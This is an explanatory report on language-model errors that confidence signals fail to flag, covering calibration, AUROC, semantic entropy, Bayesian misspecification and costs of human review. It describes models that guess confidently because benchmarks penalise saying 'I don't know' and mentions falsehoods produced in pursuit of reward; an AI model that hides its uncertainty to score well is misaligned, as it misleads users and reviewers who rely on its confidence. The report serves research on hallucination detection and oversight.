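# Calibration-blind errors: confidently wrong answers that confidence signals do not reveal, and judgements that cannot be checked

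## Confidence, calibration and the errors that confidence does not reveal

A calibration-blind error is a wrong answer that carries the same signs of confidence as a right one. Language models can make such errors on simple factual questions. In an example from *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025), a model was asked who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. It answered Geoffrey Hinton and put its confidence at 93%, but the correct answer is Michio Sugeno.

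These errors matter because developers often use confidence to decide which answers need a second look. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, which is to set a threshold on the model's uncertainty and flag every answer above it as a possible hallucination, meaning a plausible but false output. A 90% confidence threshold would send an answer at 60% to a human reviewer and let the Hinton answer through. How many errors the check catches depends on whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is separate from whether the percentages are accurate.

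### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy over many answers: of the answers at 80% confidence, 80% are right. Guo and colleagues put the condition for neural networks into a formula in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017):

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

Calibration applies to groups of answers, so one confident mistake does not show that a model is miscalibrated. A perfectly calibrated model is wrong on 7 of every 100 answers it gives with 93% confidence, and the Hinton answer could be one of them.

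The most common measure of how far a model falls short is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the answers into bands of confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 95% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers at 55%, of which 22 are right. The first band has a gap of 0.20 and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12. Chhikara used bands 0.1 wide on 4,326 short factual questions and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 35% correctly and had an ECE of 0.450. When the prompt also offered four possible answers, one of them correct, accuracy rose to 73% and the ECE fell to 0.037.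 An ECE therefore describes a model on a particular task, and changing only the question format can change it a great deal.

A low ECE does not make confidence useful for sorting answers. Take a model that states 70% for everything and is right 70% of the time:

- 70 right answers, each at 70% confidence
- 30 wrong answers, each at 70% confidence

The model is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of zero, but it lacks discrimination, the tendency of right answers to score above wrong ones. Because every answer has a confidence of 70%, a threshold of 70% or lower accepts all 30 errors, and any higher threshold rejects all 70 right answers.

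The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, what share of the right answers and what share of the wrong answers a check would accept. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) writes the area under it as a probability:

AUROC = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

C⁺ is the confidence of a randomly drawn right answer and C⁻ that of a randomly drawn wrong one. In the 70% example every such pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for random ranking. A threshold can separate all the right answers from all the wrong ones only if the AUROC is 1. Because AUROC depends only on order, it can be used to compare signals on different scales. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) prefers it to ECE for this reason, since the percentages models state are often poorly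 scaled and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values.

*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) describes the opposite case, a model whose confidence never exceeds 0.001 but still ranks every right answer above every wrong one, giving an AUROC of 1. A reader who took the confidence values literally would discard all of the model's answers, but a well-placed threshold would separate the right ones from the wrong ones without error.

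Miscalibration is often easy to repair. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommends temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw scores by a single constant before converting them into probabilities. This repair mostly leaves poor discrimination unchanged. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1 made 554 placements in a task with images, 296 of them correct, with an average token-probability confidence of 97%. Rescaling lowered the average to 53%, almost exactly the model's accuracy, and cut the ECE from 0.442 to 0.157. But confidence became no better at distinguishing mistakes from correct placements. The AUROC went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference well within sampling error.

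### Where confidence signals come from

A language model has no single built-in measure of confidence. *Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts confidence signals into four families by source: output probabilities, the model's own statements, repeated answers and internal states.

Token probability measures confidence using the probabilities from which the model generates text. A token is a word or a fragment of one, and at each step the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) takes the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in an answer, which keeps long answers from scoring low merely because they are long. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the mean is the cube root of 0.36, or about 0.71. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) uses the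 probability of the first answer token and, as a separate measure, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely candidates for that token. All of these measures require access to the probabilities, which not every vendor provides.

Stated confidence requires only a prompt asking the model how likely its answer is to be correct. Models also express doubt unprompted, with a "probably" or an "I think", but these hedges are a poor guide. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Models hedged more often when wrong (24.7%) than when right (11.1%), but the AUROC of hedging was only 0.56. In P(True), a method that lies between the first two families, the user asks the model whether a proposed answer is true, then reads the probability of the token "True" instead of a stated percentage.

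Agreement among samples relies on the randomness in text generation. A researcher asks the model the same question several times and records how often the most common answer appears. If it appears in 6 of 10 samples, the score is 0.6. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) calculates the score this way. The method needs no access to the model's internals, but ten samples take roughly ten times as much computation as one.

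The last family of methods uses the hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes on the way to its output. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on answers already marked right or wrong, so that it learns to predict the mark from the hidden states. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, for instance, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) train a small neural network on the hidden state at the last token of the answer. A probe therefore requires an open model and an answer key for its training questions.

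### Semantic entropy

Simple agreement runs into trouble when answers are free text, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different strings with the same meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure disagreement between meanings instead. They draw ten answers to a question and group them into clusters. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, a test that a second language model carries out. The semantic entropy is then the entropy of the distribution over clusters:

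SE = −Σ P(c) ln P(c)

P(c) is the probability of cluster c. The main version of the method calculates it by adding up the model's probabilities for the answers in the cluster. A simpler version, for models that do not expose probabilities, uses the fraction of samples in the cluster.

Farquhar and colleagues mention a model that sometimes names the right protein variant as the target of the cancer drug sotorasib and sometimes names a wrong one. Suppose seven of ten samples name the right variant, two name another and one names a third. The simpler version gives −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.80. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give ln 10, or about 2.30, and ten with the same meaning would give zero.

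The result depends on how the algorithm clusters answers by meaning. When a model dated the launch of a British digital television service sometimes to 1998 and sometimes to 1 October 1998, the algorithm counted two meanings and wrongly suggested a fabrication. More fundamentally, the formula does not account for correctness. Ten identical answers have an entropy of zero whether they are right or wrong, and Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not address models that are consistently wrong.

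### Errors relative to a signal

Whether an error is calibration-blind depends on how right answers score on the same signal. If a model's right answers usually carry a stated confidence of 90 to 95%, a wrong answer at 93% is indistinguishable from them. If they nearly always carry 99%, then 93% is a warning. It also depends on which signal one uses. Suppose repeated sampling of the Rosenblatt question yielded Hinton four times and six other names once each. The high semantic entropy would clearly reveal the error, although the stated confidence would not.

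Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, found such a difference in the small on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. The model stated a confidence of about 99% for almost every question. On trivia questions, this confidence had an AUROC of 0.53, close to chance, whereas agreement among five samples reached 0.75. Many errors that were not visible in the stated confidence must therefore have shown up as disagreement among the samples, although 0.75 is still far from reliable.

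In *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Ferdous (2026) found a wider gap between stated confidence and token probability. A two-billion-parameter model had to identify dishes in photographs from four options. When the photographs had lost most of their resolution, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and token probability 0.95. With about 100 photographs and an accuracy of 92%, those figures rest on roughly eight mistakes, so they are imprecise. Both signals failed when the photographs were severely darkened. Accuracy fell from 99% on clean photographs to 22%, but average confidence fell by less than 0.06 on either measure. A threshold chosen on clean photographs would still have accepted most of the dark ones.

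Repeated sampling can also miss an error that other methods can detect. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) studied systems that look up documents before answering. One system was asked which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. It looked up material on a neighbouring temple and answered "Ramesses II" in all five samples. The correct answer is Seti I. More samples would not have helped, because each would have started from the same faulty material, but comparing the answer with the retrieved passages exposed a contradiction.

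### Other names for these errors

Researchers have not settled on a name, and the existing terms do not cover quite the same cases. Tan and colleagues call an error self-consistent when the model's default answer is wrong and 15 random samples all mean the same as that answer. Julka's silent errors are wrong answers with no measurable spread, in practice across five samples. Fewer errors qualify when more samples are drawn. If a model repeats a mistake 90% of the time, five independent samples will all contain it in 59% of cases, but fifteen will in only 21%, so rates from the two studies are not directly comparable. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) uses the looser term "stable errors" and likens a confidence check to a teacher who rechecks only the answers on which a student hesitated.

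Simhi and colleagues count a wrong answer as a high-certainty hallucination only if the model reliably answers the question correctly when asked directly, but gives the wrong answer with high certainty after a slight change in the prompt. The Hinton answer would qualify only if the same model could also produce Sugeno's name. *HACK* (2025) also sorts hallucinations by certainty and by whether the model knows the answer. Requiring that the model know the answer separates failures to use knowledge from false beliefs. This helps in studying causes, but a reviewer who relies on confidence would miss both kinds of error.

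The problem is older than chatbots. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (2020) looked for confident mistakes in classifiers after calibrating them with temperature scaling, so that inflated confidence alone would not explain the mistakes it found.

"Calibration blindness" already has another meaning. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, use it to mean that AUROC ignores miscalibration. They imagine two models that are both right 65% of the time, one reporting 65% confidence and the other 99%. The second is badly overconfident, but both get the same AUROC because the ranking of their answers is the same. In this report, a calibration-blind error is a single wrong answer that a given confidence signal fails to set apart from correct ones, and even a well-calibrated model can make one.

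### Questions with and without an answer key

Calibration, AUROC and the notion of an error all presuppose that an answer is right or wrong. A list of prizewinners shows whether an answer to the Rosenblatt question is right. But whether a frail patient should have an operation that may add months of life but require weeks in hospital is only partly a factual question. The odds of surviving the operation can be checked against outcomes. Whether the extra months are worth the weeks in hospital is a normative judgement, and two doctors who agree on every fact may still disagree about it. Researchers can score a model's recommendation against a proxy label such as the majority view of a panel, but the score then measures agreement with the panel. Woo and colleagues make this distinction even in mathematics and general knowledge, where they treat the majority vote of three judging models as a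 stable reference and not as the truth. For a normative judgement, there may be no truth for the vote to approximate, and in that case it is unclear what a confidence of 93% would have to match.

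## Theory: how wrong answers come with low uncertainty and pass a confidence check

Most confidence signals for language models measure spread, meaning how much the answers a model would give differ from one another. Spread is low when a model puts 97% of its probability on one answer or repeats that answer in every sample, but the answer can still be wrong. In statistics, variance is the scatter of estimates around their own average, and bias is the distance between that average and the true value. When a model has low variance and high bias on a question, its wrong answer passes a confidence check.

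### Spread and bias

Suppose a thermometer reads 2 degrees too high and its readings scatter with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees. The room is at 20 degrees, so the readings average about 22. Someone unaware of the fault takes 100 readings and calculates the standard error of their average, 0.5/√100 = 0.05 degrees. The 95% confidence interval is about ±0.1 degrees (1.96 × 0.05 = 0.098), or roughly 21.9 to 22.1, which is well above the true temperature.

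More readings do not help. The expected squared error of the average of n readings is

bias² + variance/n = 2² + 0.5²/n

This comes to 4.25 for one reading and 4.0025 for a hundred. The interval is a tenth as wide, but the error is almost the same. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high produces the same readings as an accurate thermometer in a room that is 2 degrees warmer, so no analysis of the readings alone can tell the two apart. Checking the thermometer against a second one or in a glass of melting ice could.

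Sampling a language model ten times shows how much its answer varies, but all ten samples share whatever error the model learned. Token probability measures much the same variation without repeated sampling, since an answer with a probability of 97% should appear in about 97 of 100 samples. Stated confidence is a partial exception. The model generates it as separate text, so it could in principle be low for an answer that the model always repeats.

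### Certainty under a wrong model

Bayesian statistics has a formal counterpart to the faulty thermometer. A Bayesian analysis starts from a set of hypotheses, each with a prior probability. It multiplies each prior by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior distribution. If the set contains the true hypothesis, the posterior normally concentrates on it as data accumulate.

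Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove what happens when the set does not contain the truth. The posterior still concentrates, but around the hypothesis P with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution P₀:

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = E[ln(p₀(X)/p(X))], with X drawn from P₀

The divergence is the average log ratio of the data's probability under the truth to its probability under the hypothesis. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

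Suppose a coin lands heads half the time, but an analyst considers only two possibilities, a 60% chance of heads and an 80% chance, and thinks them equally likely at first. The 60% hypothesis is closer to the truth, with a divergence of 0.020 compared with 0.223. After 100 flips with 50 heads, the odds in its favour are 1.5⁵⁰, or about 640 million to one. The analyst is now almost certain that the chance of heads is 60%, which is false, and more flips would increase that certainty.

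The theorem requires that the observations be independent draws from a single distribution, that the prior give enough weight to the neighbourhood of the best hypothesis, and that the set of hypotheses not be too complex. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that the usual requirement on the prior is not sufficient by itself. *Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) reviews results in which, under suitable conditions, the posterior from a wrong model approaches a bell curve, as it would under a correct one. *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions for one broad class of models without the usual smoothness assumptions.

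The analyst could still discover the mistake about the coin by testing how well the winning hypothesis fits the data. Over 1,000 flips it predicts 600 heads, give or take about 15, so a count near 500 would rule it out. The posterior contains no such test because it compares the hypotheses only with one another. A test of fit would not reveal the mistake about the thermometer, because a bell curve centred on 22 describes the readings perfectly. The mistake there is assuming that the average reading is the room's temperature.

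These theorems apply to language models only by analogy, because a language model is one fitted network, not a posterior over hypotheses, and its training text is not a set of independent draws. But training works in a closely parallel way. In pretraining, the first stage, a network learns to predict text from a large corpus by minimising the cross-entropy loss, E[−log p̂(x)], where p̂(x) is the probability the model gives to a text x from the corpus. This is equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the distribution of the training text to the model. Pretraining therefore moves the model towards the distribution of the text, and towards the truth only to the extent that the text is true.

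### Misconceptions repeated in training text

Suppose nine out of ten training passages that answer a question repeat one misconception. A model that matched its training text perfectly would give the misconception a probability of 90%. If the remaining passages all gave the correct answer, the semantic entropy would be about 0.33, compared with 2.30 for ten samples with ten different meanings. The correct answer would appear about once in ten samples and look like a random error.

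The mathematics establishes this only for a model that fits the text perfectly. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) lists copied falsehoods among the causes of error, under the heading "garbage in, garbage out". It cites experiments in which models reproduced errors from their training data, but offers no formal treatment. It also notes that post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, removes some of these errors, including common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Experiments have therefore shown that models copy falsehoods, but how many of the confident errors in today's assistants come from copying is still conjecture.

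### Errors learned from correct text

Pretraining would produce errors even if every sentence in the corpus were true. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the generation of text with an easier task, deciding whether a given text is valid. They build a test set in which half the examples are valid texts and half are random errors, and they turn the language model into a classifier that accepts any text whose probability exceeds 1/|E|. Here |E| is the number of possible errors and |V| the number of valid texts. Their bound is

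err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of the test set that the classifier gets wrong. The last term, δ, is the difference between how often the model generates texts to which it assigns a probability above the threshold and how often those texts occur in the training distribution. It is a weak form of miscalibration that concerns the probabilities of whole texts at a single threshold, not the match between confidence and accuracy. Pretraining tends to make δ small because, if δ were not zero, rescaling the probabilities above the threshold would lower the loss, so training would not have reached a minimum.

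The bound matters for facts such as birthdays, where no pattern links names to dates. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so no classifier can judge a date that is missing from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues use an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing to derive a rule of thumb that the error rate should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had proved a similar bound, but its analysis did not include prompts or the option of answering "I don't know".

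However, the theorem is about errors in general, and errors of this kind should be easy to detect. If a model has no information about a birthday, its guesses should vary. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn, so all three answers were wrong, but the disagreement between them would have revealed the error. The cause of false answers with the strongest proof is therefore a poor explanation of calibration-blind errors.

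A second cause in the same theory fits better, which is that some models cannot represent a concept well however much data they see. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3 each time, never the correct answer, 1. With only two distinct answers, the semantic entropy is at most ln 2, or 0.69. Kalai and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model receiving text as chunks, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", instead of single letters. A related model that spells the word out before answering counts correctly.

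Their simplest case is a trigram model, an older design that predicts each word from the two words before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" and the same sentence with "He", it uses only "out of" in both, so it cannot tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If the two sentences are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, and its even split of probability reflects that. If 95% of the sentences instead begin with "He", a trigram model fitted to them will give "his mind" a probability of 95%. Of all its "his mind" answers, 95% are right, so they are perfectly calibrated. But the errors all fall on the sentences that begin with "She", where the model still puts 95% on the wrong ending because its confidence is an average over two cases it cannot distinguish.

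### Grading that rewards guessing

Developers could reduce errors by training models to say "I don't know", but most tests of language models discourage it. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice when a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing. A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, while abstaining scores zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth making. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

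Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe a case where accuracy scoring favours the less reliable model. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained, but o4-mini still scored slightly higher on accuracy.

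They propose to state a penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points and abstaining scores zero, the expected score of a guess is

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive exactly when q is greater than t. A penalty of 3 points, for instance, makes it worthwhile to answer only above 75% confidence. When the researchers stated such penalties to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right. The models would have done better to abstain from every question.

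The argument about incentives rests on a proof, a count of benchmarks and a conjecture. The proof identifies the best strategy under a given marking scheme. The conjecture is that developers select and tune models for benchmark scores, and that the models learn to guess as a result. This is plausible but much harder to establish. The negative scores are consistent with it, but other flaws in training could also have made the models too willing to answer.

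Rewarding guesses alone does not make a wrong answer look like a right one on every signal. A model that has learned never to abstain may still give its guess a low token probability, or guess differently in each sample. The first sign of doubt to disappear is the most visible one, the model's admission that it does not know. A user who relies on the answer's wording loses that warning, but a check based on sampling may still detect the doubt.

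### Post-training that narrows the range of answers

Other effects of post-training can reduce the spread itself. Suppose a pretrained model gives a wrong answer a probability of 50%, the right answer 30% and another wrong answer 20%. Sharpening, in its simplest mathematical form, raises each probability to a power and rescales the results to sum to one. Cubing them gives 78%, 17% and 5%. This adds no information about the question, but it raises the chance that five samples all repeat the leading error from 3% to 29%. If the right answer had been the most likely, sharpening would have made the model more accurate, so it can improve overall performance while hiding some of the remaining errors.

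Real post-training is more complicated, but measurements point in the same direction. OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, reprinted by Kalai and colleagues, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred outputs, and worse calibration afterwards. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) compared the entropy of model-generated text with the models' log loss on human-written text, which is the average −log probability they give to its tokens. The two match when a model's uncertainty is as large as its actual difficulty in predicting human text. Training models to follow instructions lowered the entropy and raised the loss, so the models became more certain but worse at predicting human text.

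Cao and colleagues studied only continuations of encyclopaedia passages, stories and computer code, which usually have no single correct answer. The effect grew with model size in one family of models, but this pattern did not hold across families. Before instruction tuning, the models had too much entropy rather than too little, and the excess grew as the generated text got longer.

*The Alignment Paradox* (2026), which bears more directly on factual errors, reports that more than 68% of one class of errors in instruction-tuned models persisted through ten resamplings. Among answers with a token probability of at least 0.95, agreement between samples barely separated right from wrong, with an AUROC of 0.535 for one model and 0.516 for another. The paper measured the persistence, but its explanation, that the models develop stable wrong answers, is an interpretation.

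### A shared source of error outside the model

Systems that look up documents before answering can produce the same effect even if the model's own knowledge is sound. Julka writes the probability of an answer r to a question q as an average over the bundles of documents c that the system might retrieve:

P(r | q) = Σ P(r | q, c) × P(c | q)

If the system almost always retrieves the same bundle, c*, the sum reduces to P(r | q, c*). Any fault in that evidence then affects every sample, as with the Osireion question. The formula follows from the rules of probability, but how often real systems reach this state has to be measured. Julka treats the rate of unanimous errors as an upper limit on how often this happens, because an overconfident model or an ambiguous benchmark question can also produce them.

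### What a confidence check catches

Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers. Its confidence is 95% for 8,000 of them, and 400 of those are wrong. Its confidence is 60% for the other 2,000, and 800 of those are wrong. Accuracy matches confidence in both groups, so the model is perfectly calibrated. A check sends every answer below 80% confidence to a human reviewer. If the reviewer recognises every error, the check catches 800 of the 1,200 errors and lets 400 through.

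Suppose 300 of the errors in the low band had come with 95% confidence instead. The model would have made the same number of mistakes, but the check would have missed more of them.

| | Original model | With 300 errors moved |
|---|---|---|
| Answers at 95% confidence | 8,000 (400 wrong) | 8,300 (700 wrong) |
| Answers at 60% confidence | 2,000 (800 wrong) | 1,700 (500 wrong) |
| Errors caught | 800 of 1,200 (67%) | 500 of 1,200 (42%) |
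| Errors passed | 400 | 700 |
| AUROC | 0.77 | 0.64 |

The second model is no longer calibrated. Its high band is labelled 95% but is right 92% of the time, and its low band is labelled 60% but is right 71% of the time. A developer can recalibrate the model by relabelling the bands with their true accuracies. But 92% is still above the threshold and 71% is still below it, so the check reviews the same 1,700 answers and catches the same 500 errors. Both models are now calibrated and right 88% of the time, yet the check catches two-thirds of the first model's errors and less than half of the second's.

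### Why recalibration does not change the ranking

The same holds for any recalibration that replaces each confidence c with g(c), where g is strictly increasing, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Take two answers with confidences a and b. If a < b, then g(a) < g(b). If a = b, then g(a) = g(b). Every pair of answers therefore keeps its order, and so does the whole list from least to most confident. A team that reviews the 2,000 least confident answers will review the same ones before and after, apart from how it breaks ties. The AUROC is also unchanged:

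P(g(C⁺) > g(C⁻)) + ½ P(g(C⁺) = g(C⁻)) = P(C⁺ > C⁻) + ½ P(C⁺ = C⁻)

A check that flags answers with c < t flags exactly the same answers after recalibration if its threshold becomes g(t), because c < t exactly when g(c) < g(t). So every combination of workload and errors caught that is possible after recalibration was already possible with some threshold on the old scores.

If the developer keeps the threshold at 80% and recalibration moves a band from 85% to 75%, the check will start to flag answers in that band for review. It will catch more errors, but raising the threshold would have had the same effect. Methods outside the proof can change the ranking. Recalibration that merges several bands creates ties and discards information, and recalibration that also uses the question's topic can reorder answers. Temperature scaling can reorder answers slightly when there are three or more options,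 because the new confidence depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the others.

Recalibration does improve the forecast of how many errors get through. If the high band is labelled 95%, an operator would expect 5% of its 8,300 answers, or 415, to be wrong. In fact 700 are wrong, as the corrected label predicts. The better forecast can change a decision about whether to use the system, even though it does not identify any of the 700 wrong answers.

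A calibrated average can also hide a group of questions on which confidence is badly wrong. Suppose 400 of the original 8,000 high-confidence answers concern one specialised topic, and half of those are wrong. The other 7,600 contain the remaining 200 errors and are 97% right. The band as a whole is still 95% right, but 95% confidence is far too high for the specialised topic. Woo and colleagues checked calibration separately within categories of questions. Of the 13 models they tested, the one with the best overall ECE did poorly when they required both accuracy and calibration within each category. A model with a worse ECE scored about eleven times higher. Across 17,420 predictions, average confidence was only 0.005 higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In 21 of 52 combinations of model and dataset, it was higher for the wrong ones.

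### The ceiling on checks based on agreement

For checks that rely on agreement among samples, there is a limit that no choice of threshold can overcome. Let s be the share of a model's errors for which all samples agree. A check that flags only answers with some disagreement will flag none of these, so its recall, the share of errors it catches, satisfies

recall ≤ 1 − s

A check that flags every disagreement reaches this ceiling, and one that tolerates some disagreement may fall below it. The ceiling applies to both majority share and semantic entropy, because each has the same value for every unanimous set of answers. At five samples, Julka found s to be 42% in one system and 59% in another, which gives ceilings of 58% and 41%.

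The AUROC also has a ceiling. A unanimous error has the highest possible confidence, so a right answer can match its confidence but not exceed it. Even if every right answer were unanimous, the AUROC could not exceed 1 − s/2, which is 0.79 when s is 42%.

Drawing more samples lowers s, but only up to a point. Suppose a model makes 1,000 errors. It repeats 300 of them in every sample, 400 in 90% of samples and 300 in half of samples. With five independent samples, about 546 errors will show no disagreement, and the ceiling is 45%. With fifteen samples, the number falls to about 382 and the ceiling rises to 62%. With a hundred, the ceiling is 70%, and further sampling cannot raise it because the model always repeats the remaining 300 errors. Tan and colleagues classify errors as self-consistent using fifteen samples, so their category would contain these 300 and about 82 others from this example.

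The ceiling applies to agreement within a single system, but not to every signal. *The Alignment Paradox* found that the entropy of the model's final-layer predictions separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.686 and 0.732. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that even among the 5% of answers with the least spread within a model, disagreement with other models was significantly higher for the wrong ones. However, a second model helps only where its errors differ from those of the first, because two models that learned the same misconception will agree on it.

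### The price of a stricter threshold

In the original 10,000-answer example, raising the threshold above 95% would catch every error, but only because a human would review every answer. Reviewing the 2,000 answers in the low-confidence band catches 800 errors, or one for every 2.5 reviews. Reviewing the other 8,000 catches the remaining 400, or one for every 20 reviews.

If a model is calibrated, finding one error among answers with confidence p takes an average of 1/(1 − p) reviews. That is 10 reviews at 90%, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. The signal cannot rank answers that share the same confidence, so a reviewer may as well pick among them at random.

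Whether the extra reviews are worth it depends on what a missed error costs. Suppose a review costs $5 and a missed error costs $50. Reviewing only the low band then costs $10,000 in reviews and $20,000 in missed errors, or $30,000 in total, while reviewing everything costs $50,000. If a missed error costs $200 instead, reviewing only the low band costs $90,000, and reviewing everything still costs $50,000. In general, an answer is worth reviewing when its confidence is below 1 − c/L, where c is the cost of a review and L is the cost of a missed error. The reply is therefore correct when missed errors are expensive enough, but the confidence check then saves no work because every answer is reviewed.

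A check based on agreement may have no stricter setting. Once it flags every disagreement, only unanimous answers are left, and catching more errors means reviewing some of those too. A stricter check also loses right answers if the system withholds what it flags. In the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues, each model answered twice and abstained if its two answers were inconsistent. The published scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro's errors fell from 28% of questions to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%.

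Combining different signals can make the accepted answers more reliable, but it can also exclude most answers. Julka tested a rule that accepts an answer only if the samples agree, the retrieved passages support the answer and the retrieval itself looks sound. The rule accepted only 7.7% of answers, and 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Out of 1,000 answers, 923 would go to a reviewer and about six wrong ones would still pass. Outside the domain that Julka used to calibrate the rule, only 81.6% of accepted answers were right.

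## Experiments on questions with known answers

When the correct answers are known, researchers can count the wrong answers that a given signal fails to distinguish from right ones, but the count depends on which errors they include. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. The definition excludes consistent errors that occur because a model learned from erroneous data, produces falsehoods in pursuit of a reward, or reasons in a systematically faulty way.

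In a test by Farquhar and colleagues across 30 combinations of six models and five question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for separating right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.687 for a classifier trained on hidden states. Some of the wrong answers were consistent errors, so they treat 0.790 as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations. They also infer that confabulations are a principal category of error, since the classifier could detect other kinds too and still did worse. That inference is weaker, because a simple classifier trained on 400 examples per dataset could have done worse for other reasons.

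A method can have a good overall score and still fail to detect a whole group of errors. If each group of errors is compared with the same set of correct answers, the overall AUROC is the average of the groups' AUROCs, weighted by the share of errors in each. Suppose 80% of a model's errors vary between samples and have an AUROC of 0.88, while the other 20% never vary and have an AUROC of 0.46. The overall AUROC is about 0.80, even though the method does no better than chance at telling the second group from correct answers.

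### Errors repeated in every sample

The values 0.88 and 0.46 come from Tan and colleagues, who measured the two groups separately. They generated the model's default answer to each question at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely next token. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, compared this answer with the reference answer. For each wrong answer, they then drew 15 samples at temperature 0.5 to look for self-consistent errors.

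The sampling temperature affects how many errors count as self-consistent. A temperature below 1 shifts probability toward the most likely tokens, and a temperature of 0.5 does this by squaring each probability and rescaling them to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives a one-token wrong answer a probability of 80% and the right answer 20%. At temperature 1, all 15 samples would repeat the error only 3.5% of the time. At 0.5, the probability of the wrong answer rises to 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, and the chance of 15 repeats rises to 40%. Some self-consistent errors may therefore be answers that the model was noticeably less than certain of at temperature 1.

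Tan and colleagues compared detection methods on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, SciQ (science exam questions) and TriviaQA (trivia). Each test had two versions with the same number of errors, one in which every wrong answer was self-consistent and one in which none was. The table gives the range of AUROCs over the eight combinations of model and question set.

| Confidence signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors | Drop |
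|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 | 0.33–0.47 |
| Token probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 | 0.15–0.23 |
| P(True) | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 | 0.09–0.15 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 | 0.08–0.18 |
| Probe trained on the same question set | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 | 0.06–0.14 |

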